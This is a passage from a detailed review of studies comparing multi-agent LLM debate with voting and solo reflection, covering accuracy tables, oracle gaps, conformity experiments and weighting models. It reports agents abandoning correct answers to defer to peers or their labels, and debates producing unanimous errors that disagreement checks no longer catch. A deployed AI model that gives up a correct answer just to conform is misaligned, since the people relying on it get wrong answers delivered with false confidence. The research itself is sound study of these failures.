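The calculation closely matches the result for Ministral on GSM-Hard. At these rates, each round removes about four fifths of the remaining distance to the resting point, so two revisions would lower the agents' average accuracy from 24.7% to 13.7%. The vote then raised the group's accuracy above that of its average agent, to 20.7%.

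Qwen's agents were still well short of their resting point on GSM-Hard, because rates this low close only about a quarter of the remaining gap in each round. At constant rates, two revisions would have raised their accuracy from 25.6% to 47%, but it reached 56.1%. A larger share of the wrong agents must have corrected themselves in the first revision than in the last, so constant rates describe Qwen's debate poorly. The rates and the final accuracies come from the same debates, so none of this tests the rule independently.

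Qwen's exchanges on MMLU-Hard were close to neutral. Bertalanič and Fortuna call them constructive, because wrong agents flipped more often than right ones, and they blame the vote for the group's low score. But about 60 of every 100 agents were right, so there were fewer wrong agents to flip, and in the last revision roughly eight agents became right and eight became wrong.

Voting added less accuracy after debate than after reflection in five of the six cases. On GSM-Hard, Llama's average agent was right 36.9% of the time after debate and 32.2% after reflection, in which each agent revised its answer alone. Voting then added 2.4 points after debate and 8.8 after reflection, which put the reflection group ahead. The same reversal occurred for Qwen on GSM-Hard and for Llama on MMLU-Hard. In these cases, debate made the individual agents more accurate but made their errors so similar that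 voting could correct few of them.

### Right answers that the group had and lost

Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer. The oracle gap is oracle accuracy minus the group's accuracy, and it measures how often the vote selects a wrong answer even though an agent had the right one.

| Task | Model | Oracle, debate | Gap, debate | Oracle, alone | Gap, alone |
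|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 5.7 | 70.3% | 9.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.0% | 32.3 | 67.0% | 18.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 9.3 | 54.7% | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 13.7 | 87.7% | 21.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 81.0% | 19.0 | 88.0% | 22.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 24.3 | 89.3% | 41.7 |

The gap was larger for agents that revised alone than for agents that debated in every case except Ministral on GSM-Hard, although Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the gap in debate as a sign that agents discard right answers to conform. A large gap can result from varied answers alone. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, while the average agent would be right 25% of the time. Debate usually narrows the gap by removing minority answers, whether right or wrong.

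Oracle accuracy is more informative on GSM-Hard, where a lucky guess is very unlikely. In Ministral's groups, at least one agent initially had the right answer on 57.0% of questions. This share rose to 67.0% when the agents revised alone and fell to 53.0% when they debated.

Across the three runs, Ministral's group solved a GSM-Hard problem by reflection but not by debate in 100 cases, and by debate but not by reflection in only 17. In 56 of the 100 cases, most agents had been right before the debate started. The first vote was right in only about 83 cases overall, so debate apparently overturned most of the correct initial majorities.

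### Answer limits, larger models and a reasoning model

The limit on answer length may have contributed to this collapse. On GSM-Hard, an agent could write at most 350 tokens, and its peers saw only about 140 tokens of its reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna had first used the same limit on MMLU-Hard, where 82.2% of Ministral's answers were unreadable by the end of debate because the agents ran out of room before stating a result. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, debate trailed reflection by 3.3 points for Ministral, down from 26.3.

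They kept the lower limit on GSM-Hard because more than 99% of answers there were readable, but the scoring software may have read numbers from unfinished solutions. The reported token counts seem to cover only the final round, since thirty separate Ministral answers would have used more than the totals given. If so, Ministral's answers in the last round of debate averaged 338 tokens, just under the limit. Ministral's answers were also unusually scattered. After debate, 42.3% of agents gave the most common answer, compared with 55.2% after reflection, whereas debate raised agreement for the other two models. A higher token limit doesn't reliably help Ministral, though, since one agent scored only 18.7% on GSM-Hard with the tenfold limit.

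A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, also scored lower on GSM-Hard in debate (58.6%) than alone (63.0%), though higher than with one answer (51.5%). By the last round, 96.5% of agents supported their group's most common answer. On the same task, a mixed group of five Llamas and five Ministrals scored higher in debate (62.0%) than alone (50.0%). That result comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the same mixture did worse in debate than alone on MMLU-Hard.

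In an appendix, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which it writes out a long chain of thought before answering:

| Task | One answer | First vote | Debate | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| MMLU-Hard | 85.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The agents rarely changed their answers. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored four points higher than the first vote and three points higher than reflection, a difference of only a few questions out of 100. Even so, the results give no sign that a reasoning model loses accuracy as Ministral did.

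### Twenty-three models and an equal number of answers

The largest comparison covers 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng compared three copies of each model, which answered and then revised twice, with a vote of nine independent answers. These are averages over all 23 models, with 100 questions per task:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
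|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

On every task, average accuracy was higher after debate than for a single answer. It was lower in only 11 of the 92 combinations of model and task. Ten of those drops were three percentage points or less, and the largest was phi-4's, from 72% to 66% on arithmetic. This is strong evidence that debate does not usually end below the accuracy of a single answer, at least for models of this kind.

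The gains may be somewhat inflated because a question counts as wrong if no agent gives a readable answer, which is more likely with one agent than with three. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU with one answer, which is worse than guessing, and 49% in debate. That model accounts for 1.4 points of the 6.6-point average gain on MMLU.

Debate matched the vote of nine on three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. It used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents also had to read one another's answers, though they wrote about the same amount. This comparison doesn't show that reading peers did harm, since over the whole study agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. Six extra independent answers were about as useful as two rounds of revision.

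In ten groups that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% at the first vote to 87.2% after one revision, then stayed about level over the next three revisions. Across a wider set of 80 mixed groups, however, a vote of nine answers from the same models beat debate by about one percentage point.

Ferreira and colleagues initially found that debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points. But some prompts had grown so long by the later rounds that they filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, and the agents returned empty answers. When the researchers enlarged the window and repeated the affected runs, the deficit shrank to 0.06 points. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 24% to 82%. Researchers who don't check for empty answers can easily mistake this kind of failure for agents misleading one another.

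### Agreement without more accuracy

Debate can leave accuracy almost unchanged and still make errors harder to notice. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues ran debates among three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B and gave each group a reflection control with the same number of revisions. The questions covered knowledge, ethics and safety, and the "right" answer to some of the safety questions was to refuse a harmful request.

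They also allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, because the 512-token limit that Choi and colleagues used would have cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen's responses. Choi and colleagues tested an older Qwen model, but these rates add to the suspicion that unfinished answers caused some of the losses in their experiments.

On questions where every answer was readable, three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 points for both Gemma and Qwen, and by 0.5 points for Llama. Llama's gain is within the margin of error and combines a fall from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions with a rise from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions. Only Llama was clearly more accurate after debate than after reflection, partly because revising alone had lowered its accuracy.

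In contrast, groups of all three models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. The difference was 3.1 points for Qwen (9.8% of questions against 6.6%), 3.6 points for Gemma and 7.4 points for Llama (19.2% against 11.8%). Qwen's groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions after debate, so about nine in ten of their errors were unanimous.

When a group of three agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, it chose the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen's groups ended unanimous on the same wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection.

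Batra and colleagues also used the formula for effective voters from the theory of neutral debate to calculate how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to. After three rounds, the figure was 1.07 for every model in debate, so a unanimous vote of three debaters carried little more weight than one agent's answer, and between 1.27 and 1.62 after reflection. In twelve-round runs, on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, it was 1.02 to 1.07 in debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The difference in these longer runs is large, though they included few such questions.

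### Seven judges and 22 unanimous errors

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found the same pattern in a panel of seven different models. The panel had to decide whether pieces of code were correct, and Shu established the right verdict by running each one against a full set of tests. These are the results for the 291 pieces of code on which all seven judges gave readable verdicts throughout:

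| | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

Debate corrected two errors and introduced no new ones, so the panel went from 24 errors to 22. But the judges had been unanimous on only 8 of the original 24 errors, and after three rounds they were unanimous on all 22. Checking every verdict on which the judges disagreed would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

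Debate can also make an outside check less effective. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests, and repeated this for each judge in turn. One vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. Before debate, the replacement corrected two of the panel's errors when the replaced judge had voted incorrectly. After one round of debate, it changed no outcomes.

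Most of the increase in agreement didn't depend on the judges' arguments. On the 280 pieces of code that Shu could compare across all conditions, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 43.2% to about 94% after one round of debate. It rose to 83.6%, about four fifths of that increase, when the judges judged the code again without seeing any peer's verdict, and to about 90% when they saw their peers' verdicts without the reasoning.

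Agents working alone converged much less in the experiments of Batra and colleagues, where only about 36% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection. Shu's judges had only two possible verdicts, and the sample was skewed towards easy cases. Shu excluded 309 of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one judge gave an unreadable verdict in some round. The judges had started with a four-to-three split on 28.5% of the excluded pieces, compared with 3.4% of the ones that remained. One judge caused most of the exclusions, but removing it from the panel left only 298 usable cases, and the trend was nearly the same.

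Judges changed 10% to 12% of their verdicts in the first round under every condition, with or without peers. Peers mainly influenced the direction of these changes. In the full debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones and added stock justifications, 89.5% of changed verdicts still moved towards the majority.

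## Experiments on single messages: how a right answer is given up

Comparing whole debates can show that agents gave up right answers after reading one another's messages, but not which feature of the messages caused this. In a smaller experiment, a researcher can narrow down the cause by keeping the question and the agent's first answer fixed, changing one feature of what the agent reads next, and checking whether its answer changes.

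Several explanations compete, and each suggests a different comparison:

- The agent is unstable and would have changed its answer anyway. A reflection control reveals how often that happens.
- The messages make the prompt longer, and the extra text disrupts the agent's work. In that case, irrelevant text of the same length should do as much damage.
- The agent defers to its peers. A bare answer without reasons should then be enough to move it, and a label saying who wrote the answer might matter too.
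- A wrong argument persuades the agent. It should then resist a bare answer but give way to the reasoning.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which produced 5,200 cases, each pairing one agent with one disputed question. Each agent then answered again under three separate prompts, each asking it to reconsider its first answer. The first prompt showed only that answer, the second added its peers' answers without their reasoning, and the third included the reasoning as well. Agents changed their answers in 37.0%, 46.8% and 50.6% of cases respectively.

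Comparing the three outcomes of each case shows how much it took to move the agent:

| What the agent did | Cases | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held out alone, but adopted a peer's bare answer | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Changed only after reading peers' reasoning, to a peer's answer | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
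| Changed in some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

A change towards a peer's answer is not always deference. In 55% of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing bare answers, it also changed when it saw no peers, though not always to the same answer. The agents that did yield to a bare answer moved from wrong to right slightly more often than from right to wrong.

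Of the 913 losses of a right answer in the table, 452 occurred when the agent reconsidered alone, 295 after it saw a bare answer, and 166 after it saw an argument. This sorting favours instability as the explanation, because an agent that changed its answer alone might also have deferred to a peer. On the other hand, each agent reconsidered alone only once, so some that appear to have deferred may have changed their answer on another attempt alone. Random change probably explains a minority of those cases, because of the 1,094 agents that kept their answer when alone and then changed it after seeing bare answers, only 134 moved to an answer that no peer had given.

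Agents with the right answer gave it up far less often when peers shared it. Among those that had kept their answer when alone, agents with no peer in agreement gave it up 68% of the time after seeing only the peers' answers and 96% of the time after also reading their reasoning. When three of the four peers shared the answer, agents gave it up about 6% of the time in both conditions. Wynn and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, but they had no control for instability. With that control, the results here suggest that peers probably caused most of the changes.

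Hao and colleagues also adjusted for the number of peers on each agent's side, to compare right and wrong agents with equal support. After reading the reasoning, wrong agents adopted a right answer 40.4% of the time if a peer had offered one, while right agents adopted a wrong answer 32.1% of the time. GPT-4o therefore somewhat favoured right answers. But in 49% of the cases where a wrong agent had held out alone, none of its peers was right. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning changed 107 group votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

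These shares vary a lot between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer 12% of the time when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus 74% of the time. For DeepSeek, yielding to a bare answer was more common than instability (136 cases against 84). For Qwen3-Plus, seeing peers' answers reduced how often it changed its answer to 48%. The wording of the prompt also matters. In a separate test of GPT-4o on GPQA, asking the model to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and asking it to reconsider changed 16.7%.

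### Answers that change before the agent writes

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues tested whether agents weigh their peers' arguments before reaching a conclusion, as their written reasoning suggests. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut each one off before the first word of reasoning, and forced the agent to answer immediately. They then checked how often this forced answer matched the one the agent had given after reasoning.

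| Model | Changes already settled, debate | Changes already settled, revising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, about half to two thirds of the changes were therefore settled once the agent had read its peers' messages, so the reasoning it wrote afterwards can't have produced them. An agent that changes its answer when revising alone usually does so while writing, which counts against random instability as the main cause of the changes in debate, at least for Qwen and Gemma.

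The test gives little evidence about why the agents changed their answers. When the researchers forced an answer, the agent had already read its peers' reasoning as well as their conclusions, so a good argument could have convinced it as quickly as a bare answer. The test also counts harmful and helpful changes together, and some of the questions concern moral choices with no right answer.

Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between the two conditions at 47 points, so a few more words didn't matter. Inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap to 4.6 points, which they interpret as the effect largely disappearing. But the debate figure fell only to 52.6%. Most of the shrinkage came from the figure for revising alone, which rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, perhaps because the unrelated reasoning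 weakened the influence of the agent's old answer.

### A bare answer, an argument or just more text

The same researchers measured how much of a message's influence comes from its reasoning, using the odds that an agent would choose a disagreeing peer's answer over its own previous one. For Qwen, a peer's bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8, the reasoning without its final line by 3.7, and the whole message by 7. On a logarithmic scale, where the effects can be added, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence of the bare answer and the reasoning. The share was 60% for Gemma and 66% for Llama, though the Llama figure covers only questions about values.

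Deleting the final line doesn't hide the answer, though, because an argument usually reveals its conclusion earlier. Reasoning is also longer than a bare answer. Its greater influence doesn't make it harmful, since the gains that Du and colleagues reported depended on reasoning.

Hao and colleagues came closer to isolating persuasive wrong reasoning. They selected 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had been prone to abandon a right answer. Each prompt stated that the model's earlier answer was the right one, and then showed a single peer supporting a particular wrong answer. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text (for example, that the option "fits the overall context of the question"), or made a plausible but false argument about the question itself. These are the rates at which three models adopted the wrong answer:

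| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer more often after a specific wrong argument than after generic text, by 9 to 25 points. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, but it raised adoption only for GPT-4o and lowered it for DeepSeek. In two further versions of the experiment with GPT-4o, generic text added about two points, and specific arguments added another 12 and 22. Length alone therefore can't explain the results, but it may explain part of them, because the specific arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text.

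These rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o's real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer supported, so the peer was often pushing the model back towards its own mistake. In a much less selective test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus faced questions that both had answered correctly, with three anonymous peers supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right one. Over 14,055 cases, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer 5.1% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 2.9%.

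Batra and colleagues found that peers' messages can influence a model independently of prompt length. They left the messages in the prompt, so its length didn't change, but blocked the model's attention to them (attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text). This removed all of the messages' measured influence on Llama and Gemma. It removed 80% for Qwen, most of whose layers also carry information in a way that the block doesn't affect. Long prompts do also harm some models, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's control with unrelated messages showed for Ministral.

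### The name on the message

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, examined whether agents defer because of the labels that tell them which answer is their own. They extended the urn model from their earlier *Debate or Vote*. An agent now adds $w_i$ units of weight to an answer labelled as its own and $w_j$ units to one labelled as a peer's, instead of one unit for every answer it reads.

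When an agent and its single peer disagree, "conformity" is the chance that the agent next gives the peer's answer, and "obstinacy" is the chance that it repeats its own. If $\alpha^{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha^{\text{own}}$ are the weights that the two answers had beforehand, and $S$ is the total weight afterwards, the difference between conformity and obstinacy is

$$\Delta=\frac{(\alpha^{\text{peer}}-\alpha^{\text{own}})+(w_j-w_i)}{S}.$$

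Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it treats both labels equally and adds one unit to each, it repeats its own answer 57% of the time. If it adds three units for the peer and one for itself, it adopts the peer's answer 56% of the time, even though its own answer started with more weight.

To measure the effect of the labels, Choi and colleagues removed them, showed the two answers in random order and subtracted the $\Delta$ without labels from the $\Delta$ with labels. A positive difference indicates that the agent defers to its peer, and a negative one indicates that it prefers its own answer.

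| Model | GPQA | Professional medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Eighteen of the 20 results suggest deference. Seven of those are 0.1 or less and may individually be due to chance. Without labels, nothing distinguishes an agent's answer from that of an identical copy, so $\Delta$ should average zero, but it ranged from −0.157 to 0.111. The larger of the 18 results are less likely to be due to chance. On medical questions, for example, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements with labels and 51% without them.

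One published exchange illustrates deference. The question concerns a baby with persistent diarrhoea after an intestinal infection, and the right answer is (B), a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. A Llama agent picks B. Its peer argues that the baby can't tolerate the sugar in milk, which supports B, but then gives its answer as (A), fructose intolerance. The agent reworks the question and reaches B again, then switches to A "considering the agents' opinions", even though the peer's argument gave it no reason to switch. When the same two answers appear without labels, the agent keeps B.

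Removing the labels usually reduced harmful flips by a larger proportion than helpful ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, the rate of harmful flips fell by 64% and the rate of helpful flips by 15%. Yet accuracy hardly changed. Choi and colleagues argue that their theory predicts this, since removing a label adds no evidence about the question. Agents may also have disagreed too rarely for the change to show up in overall accuracy.

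The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the labels. The standard prompt includes an instruction to consider the "other agents' opinions" in an updated response. In the version without labels, the same instruction covers both answers. Agents might therefore have moved towards their peers because the standard instruction covered only their peers' opinions.

In fact, Batra and colleagues found that models prefer text labelled as their own. They swapped an agent's previous response with its peer's, so that each appeared under the other's label. They also tested descriptions of the peer, such as "a tenured professor in this field" with a poor track record on similar questions. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied the odds of choosing the answer that the text supported:

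| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the text as the agent's own, not a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Move the text within the prompt | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Describe the peer as a professor, not a member of the public | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Give the peer a strong track record, not a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B thus appears to favour its peer in one study and itself in the other. The studies used different questions and numbers of peers. One also counted the answers agents gave after writing out their reasoning, while the other forced an immediate choice. An agent may initially favour its own text and then abandon it while reasoning, as the Llama agent did in the medical example, but neither study tested this directly. For now, the evidence that labels matter is stronger than the evidence on whether they favour the peer's answer or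 the agent's own.

The effect of track records is easier to interpret, and in all three models it was larger than the effect of status. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to a reliable source is sensible if the description is true, and it differs from yielding to a title. But an agent in an unanchored debate cannot check a peer's record.

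### Making agents more or less agreeable

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied deference in complete debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. After five rounds without a judge, seven of the 14 groups were less accurate than a single answer from their best member. Five of those seven had only two agents, so a majority vote couldn't settle their disagreements. On MMLU-Pro, all four groups of three beat a single answer, by 2 to 7 points. The abstract's statement that deference "yields lower accuracy than single-agent baselines" holds for only half of the groups. The study also didn't compare the debates with a round-0 vote or a reflection control.

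Yao and colleagues tried to link these results to deference by having GPT-5-mini read the debates and score how far each agent echoed the others. On CommonsenseQA, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. But they had prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so the scores and the rate of abandoned answers partly count the same events. A second measure, "disagreement collapse", is the share of groups that began split, with at least one right agent, and did not end unanimously right. It reached 86% for pairs of Llamas, but this includes pairs that stayed split, which can happen when an agent stubbornly keeps a wrong answer.

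The more informative test varied the agents' instructions, using eight prompts that ranged from putting accuracy first, even if that meant disagreeing, to pleasing the other agents. On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents scored from 82.0%, when both had the most agreeable prompt, to 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without any such instruction. Mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama scored from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without an instruction.

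Extra deference therefore lowered accuracy, but discouraging deference raised accuracy by at most about a point, even for the best of the 45 or 81 combinations tested. Either the models' ordinary deference lowers these pairs' accuracy only slightly, or the prompts did not remove much of that deference.

Hao and colleagues tried a firmer instruction telling agents not to change "merely because other agents selected a different option". They first gave it to agents that were right according to the answer key, had held out alone and seemed most likely to yield. It reduced the share that abandoned their answers from 53% to 39%. They then gave it, without using the answer key, to the fifth of all agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful changes by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

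## Experiments in which debate beats voting

A vote discards a correct answer that only a minority gives, but in a debate the other agents can adopt it if they recognise the better argument. Some of Wynn and colleagues' groups gained accuracy, mostly on word problems, though not necessarily for this reason. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that plain debate can beat a large vote. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote of 20 independent answers.

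### Debate against a vote of 20

Four copies of the model answered each question and then revised their answers three times, for a total of 16 answers per debate. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the same budget as 20 separate answers, although debaters also have to read each other's answers. They ran the comparison on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The last five tests in the table are subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

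| Test | Questions | Qwen3-4B: vote | Qwen3-4B: debate | OLMo-3-7B: vote | OLMo-3-7B: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 (school maths contest) | 739 | 91.2% | 92.7% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| MATH500 | 300 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| GPQA | 346 | 49.1% | 52.3% | 35.5% | 39.3% |
| Moral questions | 60 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Computer science | 60 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 61.7% | 68.3% |
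| Accounting | 60 | 75.0% | 76.7% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Medicine | 60 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Average | | 71.6% | 74.8% | 58.2% | 60.1% |

The average gives 60 moral questions the same weight as 739 contest problems. Qwen's debaters got 12 more moral questions right than the vote did, which accounts for 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead. Without the moral questions, debate leads by 0.8 points (78.3% against 77.5%). Counting every question equally is fairer, and it puts debate ahead by 2.0 points for Qwen (33 of 1,685 questions) and 0.5 points for OLMo (8 questions). With OLMo, debate beat the vote on GPQA, accounting and computer science but lost on both maths tests.

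Zhao and colleagues later repeated the debates five times with different random seeds, and the results make the scores on the moral questions look even less reliable. Qwen's plain debate scored 67.7% on them, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, compared with 50.0% in the main experiment. That difference is too large to be chance, and the paper gives the same sampling settings for both. OLMo's accounting score fell to 57.0%, about the same as the original vote, while its chemistry and medicine scores rose by 12 and 9 points. The repeats did not include the vote, so they can't confirm that debate beats it. They compared plain debate with groups of deliberately varied agents, which scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on average.

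Debate did improve on a second baseline, the debaters' own first vote. Over five rounds, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on GPQA, 4.0 on MMLU-Redux, 1.9 on AMC12 and 0.8 on OlympiadBench. It did not change on MATH500.

Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller and older model, gained almost nothing under the same protocol. Zhao and colleagues plot the two models side by side, but the plot probably overstates the difference between them. The Qwen3-4B curve covers only GPQA and MMLU-Redux, where debate helped that model most, while the Qwen2.5-3B curve also covers the two maths tests.

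### Recovered, found and spoiled answers

To see where a gain comes from, Zhao and colleagues sort questions by what the agents answered at round 0. Let $A$ be the share of questions that the first vote gets right, $H$ the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $Z$ the share on which no agent is right. The debate recovers a fraction $R$ of the second group, finds the right answer for a fraction $I$ of the third, and spoils a fraction $L$ of the first. Its gain over the vote is then

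$$G = H R + Z I - A L.$$

This holds for any debate because it only counts changes. $A+H$ is the group's oracle accuracy at round 0, and $H$ is the oracle gap, which Zhao and colleagues call "recoverable headroom".

The table works through two invented debates that start from the same answers to 100 questions:

| Situation at round 0 | Questions | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote is right | 70 | Spoils 3 | Spoils 7 |
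| Only a minority is right | 12 | Recovers 6 | Recovers 3 |
| No agent is right | 18 | Finds 1 | Finds 1 |
| Right after the debate | | 74 | 67 |

The second debate loses three points even though it recovers a quarter of the right minority answers and spoils only a tenth of the right votes. With 70 right votes and 12 right minority answers, the recovery rate must be almost six times the spoiling rate to break even, unless the agents also find new answers.

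Zhao and colleagues made 500 variants of Qwen3-4B by adding small random changes to its weights, then picked four that tended to get different questions right. The four debated 300 MMLU-Redux questions. Their first vote was right on 217, and on another 35 the right answer was present but lost the vote. After the debate, they were right on 229. They recovered 16 of those 35 and got 2 questions right that none of them had initially answered correctly, but switched to a wrong answer on 6 that the first vote had right.

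Plain debate between unaltered copies depended less on recovering right answers held by a minority. Averaged over five benchmarks, the copies recovered 53% of these answers but changed 5% of right votes to wrong ones. These effects roughly cancelled, because the vote was right on 76% of questions and a right answer was in the minority on only 7%. Much of the net gain apparently came from questions that no agent had answered correctly at first, 10% of which the copies got right after debate. The source of the gain matters because an agent could also find such answers by trying again alone. This breakdown is approximate, since averaging rates over benchmarks of different difficulty can distort them.

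A debate can fail to use correct answers that some of its members already have. When Zhao and colleagues tested four kinds of OLMo group on MATH500, a minority started with the right answer on 3.3% to 6.3% of questions, depending on the kind of group. After debate, all four kinds were still 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate than their own first vote.

Across the Qwen groups, the accuracy of the vote rose from 76.1% to 78.3% in the first two rounds of debate and then stopped improving. Over five rounds, oracle accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.3% and the share of unanimous groups rose from 66% to 96%, which left few minority answers to recover.

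### How agents can favour the right answer without outside help

The neutral model has no room for recovery beyond luck, because agents in it only count answers. Zhao and colleagues add weight for evidence, much as Liu and colleagues do with private critique. Let $Q$ be the right answer's present share of the total weight, and suppose that checking the arguments adds a total weight $W$, of which $W^*$ goes to the right answer. The right answer's share rises if and only if

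$$\frac{W^*}{W} > Q.$$

Debate helps only if the evidence from checking favours the right answer more strongly than the group already does. If the group puts 25% of its weight on the right answer, even mediocre checking will raise that share. But if the group starts at 90%, checking that puts 85% of its weight on the right answer will lower it.

The right answer can gain share and still lose the vote. Suppose three agents give a wrong answer and one gives the right one, each with one unit of weight. Checking then adds two units, 70% of them to the right answer. Its share rises from 25% to 40%, but it still trails by 2.4 units to 3.6. With the same 70% split, checking would have to add more than five units to put the right answer ahead.

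A model can supply such evidence itself when an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose four agents are asked whether 391 is prime. Three say yes, because they tried a few small divisors and none worked. The fourth writes that 17 × 23 = 391. The other agents can check that multiplication even though they failed to find the factors, and no correct multiplication supports the opposite answer. The debate therefore favours the truth without a table of primes or an outside checker. Agents can't check answers to the earlier question about the shortest day in this way.

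Zhao and colleagues tested whether models have this kind of sensitivity. For each of four combinations of model and test, they took 50 debates in which the first answers included both right and wrong ones. From these they drew pairs of correct and incorrect arguments, removed every stated answer, matched the lengths, and showed one argument at a time to an agent. They compared the agent's odds of giving the right answer after reading an argument with its odds after a neutral message. In all four combinations, correct arguments raised the odds by a larger factor than incorrect ones lowered them, typically one at least four times as large.

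An agent that believed everything it read would have moved equally far in both directions, so the asymmetry is evidence that the agents could tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. It may overstate how well they could do so, because the agents were right only 30% to 38% of the time after neutral messages. An incorrect argument often supported an answer that the agent already favoured, and so could change little.

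### Varied starts and stated confidence

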